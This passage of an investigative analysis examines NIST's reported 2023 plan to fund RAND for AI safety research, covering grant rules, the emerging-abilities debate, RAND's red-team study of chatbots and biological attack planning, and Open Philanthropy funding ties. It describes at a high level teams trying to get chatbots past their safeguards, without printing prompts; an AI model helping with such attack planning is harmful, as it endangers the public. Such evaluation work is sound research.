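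Staff could not arrange the money through an informal understanding with RAND. The Department of Commerce forbids using a memorandum of understanding in place of a grant or contract, and tells staff who expect to fund a project that they should usually plan a competition.

### Was the consortium a fair comparison?

The lawmakers contrasted the planned awards with the AI Safety Institute's consortium, whose members NIST had recruited openly. The timing makes the contrast look bad for the agency. NIST published its public invitation to join the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register on 2 November 2023. By Vaughan's account, NIST's staff told the committee that same day about the two groups they meant to pay.

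The contrast is a weak legal argument because each member had to sign a CRADA, and the law that authorises these agreements doesn't require a laboratory to advertise them or hold a competition. Under that law, laboratories should give special consideration to small businesses and preference to companies based in the United States. NIST chose to advertise because it wanted a large and varied membership.

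Organisations did not compete to join the consortium either. NIST committed to selecting those that sent complete letters of interest, first come, first served. It asked what each could contribute but did not score the quality of their research, so the committee would have had much more to complain about if NIST had awarded research money this way.

The comparison is much better as a point about fairness. NIST's invitation listed the consortium's planned work, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities and guidance on red-teaming. AI safety research for the institute would very likely have overlapped with this. A university laboratory that read the invitation would reasonably have concluded that the way to help was to volunteer. It had no way of knowing that NIST also planned to pay two organisations, and it might have offered its staff and data for free while a rival received a grant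 for similar work.

The invitation also shows how quickly NIST could publish something when it wanted to. The agency had it on file with the Federal Register by the morning of 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. NIST must have started drafting it earlier, and a notice offering money needs more clearance than one asking for volunteers. Even so, six weeks later there was no equivalent for the research awards, not even a line telling prospective members that paid work might follow. (NIST kept the open approach for unpaid members. When it renamed the consortium in 2026, NIST published a fresh invitation to send letters of interest.)

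### The case for going straight to RAND

There are decent arguments for a direct award. NIST had nine months to produce guidelines on a subject in which it had few specialists. Not many organisations outside the AI companies had tested models for dangerous capabilities, so a competition might have produced the same two or three names that NIST's staff could have listed at the start. Running a competition also takes staff time, and NIST's AI teams were small. Applicants lose time too, and a nonprofit with ten researchers can spend weeks on a proposal that fails.

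The argument from speed is the easiest to check. In the 2023 notice, NIST told applicants to expect awards about 90 business days after the end of the review. Assume that reviewers needed four weeks and that NIST took the usual 90 days in every case:

| If NIST had started on 2 November 2023 with | The award would have come around |
|---|---|
| An application under the open notice, or a direct grant | 10 April 2024 |
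| A new AI safety notice, open for 30 days | 8 May 2024 |
| A new AI safety notice, open for 60 days | 5 June 2024 |

A direct grant would have saved only the notice period of one or two months, plus the time needed to write and clear a new notice. NIST would still have needed the reviewers, the lawyers and the grants officer. Compared with an award under the open notice, a direct grant would have saved no time. In every case, the money would have arrived too late to be of much use for guidelines due on 26 July. Even if it had arrived in April, researchers would have had only 15 weeks to hire people, run a study and write it up while NIST was finishing its drafts.

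NIST could perhaps have beaten these dates by prioritizing the awards, but it could have sped up a competition the same way. If it needed help within weeks, an order under an existing contract would have been better. The deadline gave NIST good reason to seek outside help but does little to justify making a grant without a competition.

The shortage of qualified bidders was real but easy to overstate. NIST later signed separate agreements with several organisations that work on testing AI, including METR and SecureBio, so at least a handful existed. Inviting applications is also the only reliable way to find out how many there are. If only two good ones arrived, the review would be quick and NIST would have evidence that it chose well, whereas twelve would show that its staff had underestimated the number of qualified bidders.

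A competition would also have helped RAND, which could have answered its critics by pointing to published criteria and a score from three reviewers. Without one, the only defense anyone could offer for the planned award was that NIST had chosen RAND.

NIST could also have amended its open notice to name AI safety research as a priority and set a date by which it would consider the first batch of applications. This would have taken some time, because an amendment goes through the same clearance as a new notice, but NIST already had the forms, criteria and review procedure. Amending the notice would have been better than either a direct grant or a full new competition.

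### What was required

As far as the public evidence shows, NIST had not broken any of these rules by the time of the letter. The rules set out what an agency must do before it makes an award, and there is no sign that NIST had made one. On 14 December it still had time to publish a notice, write a justification or direct RAND to the notice that was already open. The lawmakers were right not to accuse NIST of breaking a rule.

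The law required a merit review for a grant, and department policy required either a competition or a written justification, on one of the five grounds, for not holding one. NIST had no legal duty to mention AI safety in its general notice, to tell prospective consortium members that it might pay others, or to keep the committee informed as its plans changed. These were matters of good practice, and NIST did badly on all three.

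Whether NIST could properly have made an award to RAND without a competition depends on the type of award and the work it wanted done, and NIST has published neither. A grant for measurement research would probably have broken the department's policy. A contract for a defined service could have been proper with a published justification, and an order through one of RAND's federally sponsored centres would have needed no announcement. If NIST's staff got as far as preparing a direct grant, they would have had to write a noncompetitive justification memorandum naming the recipient, the work and the grounds for skipping a competition. The simplest way to find out would be a freedom of information request for that memorandum.

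## Was the committee right that AI safety research was too weak to build standards on?

The six lawmakers were mostly right about the state of the field in late 2023, but they supported their case badly. They claimed that one paper had "debunked" another, which it never examined. They also cited a RAND report as an example of research without academic peer review, and RAND replied that the report had been peer reviewed.

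Their complaint was about AI safety research in general, and it had six parts:

- Findings are "self-referential", because researchers in the field cite one another and rarely revise their work after criticism from outside experts.
- Researchers disagree about basic terms and principles. The letter mentions "significant disagreement", according to a Wired story that AIPressRoom reposted.
- Organisations "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims", as *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quotes the lawmakers.
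- Other researchers often cannot reproduce the results.
- Tests do not always measure what their authors claim. Specialists call this a lack of construct validity. A vocabulary quiz sold as a test of general intelligence would have the same problem.
- Much of the work has not gone through peer review, the assessment of finished research by other experts.

These faults matter more to NIST than to most funders, so the lawmakers had good reason to demand rigorous research. A weak study does limited harm on its own. But if NIST copied its method into a guideline, every company that followed the guideline would repeat the mistake, and the test results they reported to the government under President Biden's order would be unreliable.

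### Did anyone debunk "Sparks"?

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research posted "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long account of their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

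The paper that supposedly debunked this, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), came out a month later. It tested a different claim, that AI models acquire some abilities suddenly as they get bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

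To test whether abilities arrive gradually or all at once as models grow, researchers need a family of similar models in different sizes. Bubeck and colleagues were mainly describing what one model, GPT-4, could do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own experiments on the older GPT-3 family, and did not test GPT-4 or cite "Sparks". The two papers could both be right, because GPT-4 could do what Bubeck and colleagues saw it do however its abilities had arrived.

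Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is easiest to see with numbers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. Suppose that a task needs an answer of ten tokens, and that a researcher gives credit only when all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Here are four imaginary models, each larger than the one before:

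| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The models improve by the same amount at every step, and a researcher who counted wrong tokens would see a straight line. A researcher who counted only perfect answers would see almost nothing from the first two models, a little from the third and then a leap from 0.11 to 0.60. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they found that the approximation matched the published jumps fairly well.)

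A small test makes the leap look even sharper. With 100 questions, the weakest model in the table would average 0.1 correct answers, so it would usually score zero and look incapable, even though it would get about ten right on a test of 10,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real models. GPT-3 models seemed to learn to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers quite suddenly when only perfect answers counted. The jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, and a larger test showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the jumps an earlier researcher had identified appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a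 strict enough scoring rule.

That is good evidence that researchers' choice of score produced many of the reported jumps. But Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, so "debunked" would be too strong even for the claim they tested. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that better scoring smooths out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested.

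The lawmakers' staff may have relied on publicity about the paper. Stanford HAI's news item *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) summed it up as showing that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". Anyone who read only that could easily take the paper for a general rebuttal of excitement about AI, including "Sparks".

There were better criticisms of "Sparks". The paper describes its own approach as subjective and informal. It used a version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not access, and OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody else could rule out that the data contained problems similar to the ones tested. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. The lawmakers were complaining about this kind of secrecy and irreproducibility. However, "Sparks" is a company's paper about how capable a model is, not AI safety research, so its faults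 are weak evidence about the organisations NIST was planning to fund.

The Schaeffer paper does support two of the lawmakers' other charges, about definitions and construct validity. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it was missing from small models and present in large ones, while Schaeffer and colleagues also required it to appear suddenly, so part of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. Schaeffer's paper also shows how a scoring rule can mislead competent researchers about what they are measuring, so it would have been an excellent citation for the charge about construct validity.

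The paper is not very reassuring about safety, though. Some tasks fail unless every step is right, and for those the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A model that goes from 11 to 60 per cent on a ten-step job has become much more useful, to criminals as well as everyone else, even if its accuracy on single steps improved smoothly. But a tester who tracks the smoother score has a chance of predicting the jump. Working out which score gives the best warning is the kind of problem NIST exists to solve.

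### Preprints in a letter about peer review

The lawmakers cited both AI papers as preprints, which researchers post online before any journal or conference has assessed them. The RAND report had not been through a journal either. In their scientific argument, the lawmakers therefore relied on or criticised three works in versions that lacked academic peer review, and they accepted one as settling a scientific question.

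The committee could have avoided part of this problem, because NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed AI conference, had accepted the Schaeffer paper and gave it an Outstanding Paper award in December 2023, the month of the letter. But preprints are normal in AI research, where a model can be out of date before a journal has found reviewers. A committee that refused to read them would miss most of the debate, and safety researchers ought to be allowed to use them too.

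### Was RAND's report peer reviewed?

In October 2023 RAND published "The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks: A Red-Team Approach", by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. It described a method for testing whether chatbots would help terrorists plan a biological attack and gave some early examples of worrying answers. The comparison between people with and without chatbots was still to come.

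An updated version of the Politico story, reposted as *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), includes RAND's reply. Erin Dick, a spokesperson, said that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had gone through the same quality assurance as every RAND report, including peer review. Dick still did not answer the question about a partnership with NIST. Because RAND was willing to correct the story on one point but did not deny the reported award, its silence about the award is slightly stronger evidence that the award was real.

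According to the repost, Dick added that the research cited in the report had also been peer reviewed. That would be surprising if Dick meant all of it, because the follow-up report cites about 55 works, including newspaper articles, testimony to Congress and at least five preprints.

RAND's labels support Dick on the main point. The October report belongs to RAND's research report series, and RAND says every report in that series undergoes peer review, on its page for *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). RAND publishes less finished work as working papers, which may not have been peer reviewed, as it warns readers of *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025).

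Politico's account of the letter refers to *academic* peer review, and the lawmakers were right in that sense too. At a journal, an editor who is independent of the authors chooses the reviewers, who are usually anonymous, and can reject the paper. RAND runs the review of its own employees' work and publishes the result under its own name. It can delay a report or demand changes, but it has already paid for the work and generally wants to publish it.

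Much therefore depends on who the reviewers are. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research institutes, advises them to specify who designates the reviewers and what criteria they use. RAND says that it draws on experts both inside and outside the organisation. The January 2024 follow-up names its reviewers, which few journals do:

| Reviewer | Position | Tie to RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Li Ang Zhang | Co-director of a RAND computing centre | Employee |
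| Osonde Osoba | Senior AI researcher at a social media company | Adjunct researcher |
| James Michael Gilmore | Former director of operational testing at the Defense Department | None stated |
| Bruce Hoffman | Professor at Georgetown University | Adjunct researcher |

Several RAND managers also reviewed the work. The four reviewers in the table are serious people who between them cover AI, weapons testing and terrorism. But three of them were affiliated with RAND, and RAND does not describe any of the four as a biologist. A journal editor would probably have wanted at least one biologist and fewer reviewers with ties to RAND.

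Institutional review can be more independent than this. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Reports*, authors receive the comments without the reviewers' names, and the institution publishes the names when it releases the report. Peer review rules from the White House budget office (OMB) require federal agencies to deal with reviewers' conflicts of interest and to adopt or adapt the academies' policies when choosing reviewers from outside government.

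Those rules, in OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), cover important science that agencies themselves disseminate. They would not have applied to everything a grant recipient published. NIST said in its *Quality Standards*, a web page archived in 2013, that it believed it did not produce or sponsor any "influential scientific information" as OMB defined it. NIST might well have classed its AI guidelines differently ten years later. Still, the lawmakers wanted NIST to hold safety researchers to the standards of "the broader federal research enterprise", and those standards vary more than the phrase suggests.

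Peer review of either kind is also a modest safeguard. RAND's reviewers all missed an arithmetic error in the follow-up, which gives 36 out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 per cent instead of about 0.02 per cent. Nothing in the study depends on that figure, and journal referees miss such errors too. For the October report, no reviewer could yet have answered the more important question of what the experiment would find. RAND had publicised alarming exchanges with chatbots before it could say whether the chatbots gave an attacker anything that a web search would not.

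### What RAND's experiment found

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which RAND published in January 2024, reported no measurable benefit from the chatbots. The researchers collected the chat logs quoted in the paper in August and September 2023, so they had not designed the experiment in response to the letter. But the paper does cite the committee leaders' press release twice, as evidence that the country needed better methods for testing AI.

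Forty-five researchers played the attackers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The main experiment used 12 three-person teams and four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan of attack, and nobody did any laboratory work.

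Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They submitted initial scores, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This method lowers the score of a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

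These were the viability scores for the 12 main teams:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up about 64 per cent of the time. The judges did not rate any plan as satisfactory.

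This was only somewhat reassuring, because 12 teams is a very small sample. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Based on their published figures, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The experiment therefore could not rule out an improvement of 0.8 on a base of 3.5, which would be worth worrying about.

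Differences between the teams also outweighed any effect of the chatbots. Three extra teams worked on the third scenario. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or chatbots, had chatbot access but scored only 2.12 and 1.25. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of published research. Its score isn't quite comparable with the others, because the team started late and only four judges scored its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

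LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users fell back on Google. A model that knows a lot but refuses to help would look the same in the study's scores as one that knows nothing. Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that these two chatbots, with their safeguards on, did not noticeably help these teams. They tested no models without safeguards. Elsewhere in the report, they more carefully state that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

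Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a different objection to RAND's work in November 2023. According to DailyAI, he asked whether someone with instructions from a chatbot would know how to do the hard laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues accept the point and say that carrying out an attack would probably be harder than planning one. Planning is therefore a poor measure of the overall danger, although a chatbot that improved plans would still be a warning.

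The experiment holds up better against the lawmakers' six charges than they might have expected. It had a comparison group, random assignment and published scores, and the result went against the fears that had prompted it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that these researchers only confirm one another's beliefs. Eight of the 55 or so references are to work by RAND or its staff, but the authors also cite sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* spread the result on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophes. The post's author did this because they had shared earlier claims of danger and thought the negative finding deserved attention.

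The report does worse on openness. Mouton and colleagues do not name the two chatbots, and they withhold the plans and the prompts that got past the safeguards, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Half of the judges came from the two organisations that supplied the teams, two from each, and the report does not state whether the judges knew which teams had used a chatbot. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* call for researchers to document their data and methods clearly "to the greatest extent feasible". It was not feasible to publish attack plans, but Mouton and colleagues could have named the chatbots. They chose not to because they did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products.

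Research on biological weapons will always involve some secrecy. The practical remedy is to let vetted outsiders see the withheld material, which a government agency is well placed to arrange. In other areas of AI, the secrecy comes mostly from the companies. Schaeffer and colleagues could not run their tests on the Google and DeepMind models PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla because outsiders had no access to them.

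### Tests in 2025 and 2026

RAND's finding applies to chatbots from the summer of 2023, and later tests are less reassuring. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks with software, and found that they could select specialised biology tools and begin to operate them. They concluded that this could lower the expertise a person needs, and recommended testing whether agents can also do design work. The EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an unsigned wiki page and so a weaker source, reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists in 2025, and that Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because of biological risks. Methods have also improved. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper way to mark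 models' answers than assembling a panel of experts. But these results describe what models can do, and estimating how much they would help an attacker takes further work. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to do this with a simple model based on historical cases and experts' estimates, and acknowledges that experts disagree about how serious the threat is. The lawmakers' criticism about construct validity therefore still looks sound, even though chatbots have become much more capable.

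### Should weak research stop NIST from funding it?

Some of the letter's supporters thought the field's main fault was its attitude to measurement. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher and co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Politico that Congress was starting to realise "how much measurement matters". Chowdhury complained of "AI governance hype" as well as AI hype, and argued that people were using scientific language to promote political views about which risks to measure. This is a fair warning for NIST, because companies will work on a danger once an agency publishes a benchmark for it, so whoever writes the benchmark helps set their priorities.

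The anonymous policy professional who named RAND to Politico went further, saying of people who worry that AI could destroy humanity, "There's no benchmarks that they're using." That was unfair to RAND, which had already run an experiment with a control group and a nine-point scale. The criticism was more accurate for risks such as loss of human control, where researchers had less to measure and no agreed way to measure it.

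RAND's own researchers were also cautious about their methods. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, a workshop report by Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), advised governments not to make specific methods such as red-teaming the centre of mandatory risk management. Guest also wrote the biological attack reports with two colleagues. The workshop report's advice was awkward for NIST, which had just been ordered to write red-teaming guidelines.

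The obvious reply to the lawmakers is that funding helps a young field improve. Many of the weaknesses in RAND's experiment came from its small size. Its 12 main teams could work up to 2,880 hours in total. A study ten times larger would need 28,800 hours, or about $2.9 million at an assumed $100 an hour, before paying any judges. That is slightly more than the $2.5 million maximum that a single project could expect from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory under the open grant notice. Few researchers can run such a study without a large funder, and if the government won't pay, AI companies and private donors will decide which studies happen.

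The lawmakers' preferred paper supports this reply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge grants from the National Science Foundation, two other federal sources and Google, so public money helped pay for work that exposed a mistake in AI measurement. Federal money has also begun to pay for research closer to LeCun's objection. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal facility, of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helps people with standard experimental tasks in biology.

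More funding would not necessarily have improved the research, though. If NIST had paid for more studies with the same small samples and the same reviewers, it would have put a government agency's name on more results that nobody could interpret. No grant would have produced much research before the July 2024 deadline, so NIST would have had to write its guidelines with the evidence it had and say plainly how uncertain it was.

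The field was too weak for NIST to turn its methods straight into standards, but that was a poor reason not to fund it. The lawmakers had not asked NIST to cancel the awards. They wanted scientific merit and transparency, which NIST could have made conditions of an award. For a study like RAND's, it could have required the researchers to register their analysis before collecting data, to hide from the judges which teams had used a chatbot, and to give a vetted outside group the prompts and the names of the models. It could also have chosen some of the final reviewers itself. None of this would have cost much, and NIST could have put the conditions in the notice for a competition.

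## Did RAND's funding and connections amount to a conflict of interest?

The six lawmakers' letter did not mention funders. The concern about funding came from the two anonymous sources in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, who said the committee was worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Politico also reported that some of the scrutiny came from inside RAND. Nine months later Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, made much wider accusations in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny.

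People have a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge something fairly and another interest that could reasonably sway them, whether or not it does. By that definition, RAND had one clear conflict on 2 November 2023, the day NIST's staff reportedly told the committee about the planned awards. Matheny was then a trustee of a body that helps choose the directors of Anthropic, an AI company whose models NIST's guidelines would cover. RAND needed to disclose Open Philanthropy's gifts, but they were no reason to turn it away. RAND's work on President Biden's executive order was more awkward for NIST, which was planning to skip the competition that would have dispelled much of the suspicion.

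### How much did Open Philanthropy give?

Politico reported that RAND had received "over $15 million" in 2023, and Cruz wrote $16 million. Cruz's figure is the exact total of two gifts from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million that October.

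Later gifts appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy left the spending of all five gifts to Matheny's discretion:

| Date | Amount | Uses that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|
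| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies |

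These come to $27 million. The true total is higher, because Open Philanthropy also mentions support in July 2024.

Politico described the 2023 money as grants for AI and biosecurity, which is slightly too narrow because the money also supported a graduate school and a China centre. But Open Philanthropy did classify the October gift under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

RAND may have received more money in 2023. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles foundations' tax filings, lists a further $10 million from Good Ventures that year, labelled only "general support". The published AI gifts have the same label in the filings, so the label doesn't show whether this money was also for AI. Until the purpose of the $10 million is known, $16 million is the right figure for the AI gifts.

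RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, so Open Philanthropy funded only a small part of the organisation, but it was much more important among RAND's private donors. Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants to RAND that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024. Money that a chief executive can spend freely is also scarce at an institution funded mainly by contracts, where the client usually chooses the research question.

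### Matheny's outside roles

Matheny became RAND's chief executive in July 2022, after leading White House policy on technology and national security, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). He had also run the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, IARPA, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The biography accompanied his testimony to the House Science Committee in June 2023, six months before the committee's leaders complained about a plan that reportedly included RAND.

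In September 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny as one of five initial trustees. The Trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested". The Trust holds a special class of shares, but those shares carry a very small financial claim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

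Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic. The explanation appeared on an Anthropic page quoted in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic gave no exact date, so he could have left before or after the press began writing about RAND and the executive order in the middle of that month.

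Cruz was therefore about nine months out of date when he called Matheny a current trustee in his September 2024 letter. He had cited the original announcement, and Anthropic does not seem to have publicised the departure until the spring of 2024. The departure does little to resolve the concern about a conflict of interest in the planned award, because Matheny was still a trustee when NIST's staff reportedly described it.

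Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, citing the institute's website. Horizon receives money from Open Philanthropy and places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. Liberty Nation, a conservative website summarising Politico's reporting, reported that there were two Horizon-funded fellows at RAND. Cruz does not say when Matheny joined the board, so Matheny may not have been a member in 2023.

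### RAND's part in the executive order

RAND does not deny helping with the order. The dispute is about how much it did and whose ideas it was promoting.

On 15 December 2023, the day after the lawmakers' letter, Politico broke the story of RAND's role in drafting Biden's AI executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises Politico as reporting that RAND consulted extensively and helped to draft the final documents. Politico's evidence came from an AI researcher and apparently a recording, according to Best of AI's summary of the article, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI*. In his letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order.

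Citing Politico, Cruz added that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" drafts. They were particularly involved in section 4, which contains NIST's safety tasks and the reporting requirements for AI companies. Alstott had worked on the White House staff before joining RAND.

RAND describes its role more modestly. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. In September 2025, another spokesperson said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

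These accounts are compatible. Officials could have asked RAND for help and received several pages of draft text, and Matheny could have known about the work without doing any of it. But Politico's AI researcher complained more specifically, in a remark Liberty Nation quotes, that RAND was "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should only have helped the administration carry out its own priorities. RAND's statement that it responded to requests does not rule this out, because an official can ask an open question and adopt whatever RAND recommends.

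Cruz also cited Alstott's September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, saying that all six of his recommendations appear in the order. That shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but not who persuaded whom. The order was very long and Biden signed it less than six weeks after Alstott testified, so much of the text must already have existed. Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew were coming, or that several other groups also wanted.

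Cruz gave RAND two weeks to reply. He asked for a detailed account of its role and for every federal grant and contract related to AI since January 2021. These records would have shown any payment from NIST up to then. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports that he also wanted a list of meetings. RAND is not known to have answered publicly. Cruz was in the minority and could not force a response, so RAND may have answered privately or not at all. The closest it came to a public reply was a statement to Fox News a year later.

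Much of Cruz's letter accuses RAND of helping the administration to censor social media, which has little to do with how NIST chose its researchers. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna financed it, mainly with money from Facebook.

### Did a funder stand to gain financially?

It is fair to ask whether there was a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had a financial interest in Anthropic. He was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

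Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both 2023 gifts, also sat on Anthropic's board, a second link that Cruz's letter does not mention. He stepped down in 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to an Anthropic statement quoted under Stein-Perlman's post. He was probably already a director when he recommended the gifts, and a director owes a duty to the company. That is a closer tie than some that Cruz did list, such as RAND's tie to OpenAI through Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

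Politico reported critics' theory that people close to the leading AI companies promote fears of catastrophe to hold back competitors or distract regulators. Moskovitz could have profited from the planned award in this way only if NIST had paid RAND and adopted its methods, AI companies had followed those methods, and the cost had fallen more heavily on Anthropic's rivals than on Anthropic.

That last step is doubtful. NIST's guidelines were voluntary. The order's reporting requirements did apply to companies developing the most powerful models, but Biden set the initial threshold for most models at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, could hope to reach that soon, so a small competitor would have had nothing to report.

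A financial motive is possible, since a $500 million stake in Anthropic needs to rise by only 3.2 per cent to cover $16 million in gifts, although Moskovitz's stake was presumably worth much less in 2023. But there is no evidence that he or Muehlhauser asked RAND for anything that would help Anthropic, and most of the known uses of the money, such as funding a graduate school, would have been an odd way to raise Anthropic's share price.

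Matheny's position was different. He had no known financial stake in Anthropic, but his duties included helping to choose its directors. Suppose RAND had used NIST's money to design a test for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's models had then done better on it than OpenAI's. OpenAI could reasonably have complained that the head of RAND had this role at Anthropic, and the result could have lost credibility even if nobody had cheated.

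The Trust exists to stop Anthropic from putting profit before safety, so a trustee might be harder on the company than other people would be. But a trustee would also want Anthropic to look careful, since that would show that the Trust was working. Matheny's resignation was the right remedy. It would have been better if he had resigned before NIST began talking to RAND, or if Anthropic had announced the resignation at the time.

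### Did a funder's priorities decide which risks RAND studied?

This objection is stronger than the financial one, partly because Open Philanthropy stated its priorities openly. It wanted more work on the risks of advanced AI, and it explained the April 2023 gift by saying it was impressed by Matheny's record in that area. Critics told Politico that effective altruists, a group in which Politico included Matheny and Alstott, overemphasize catastrophes for which there is little evidence. According to DailyAI, critics feared that RAND would neglect problems such as racial bias and copyright infringement.

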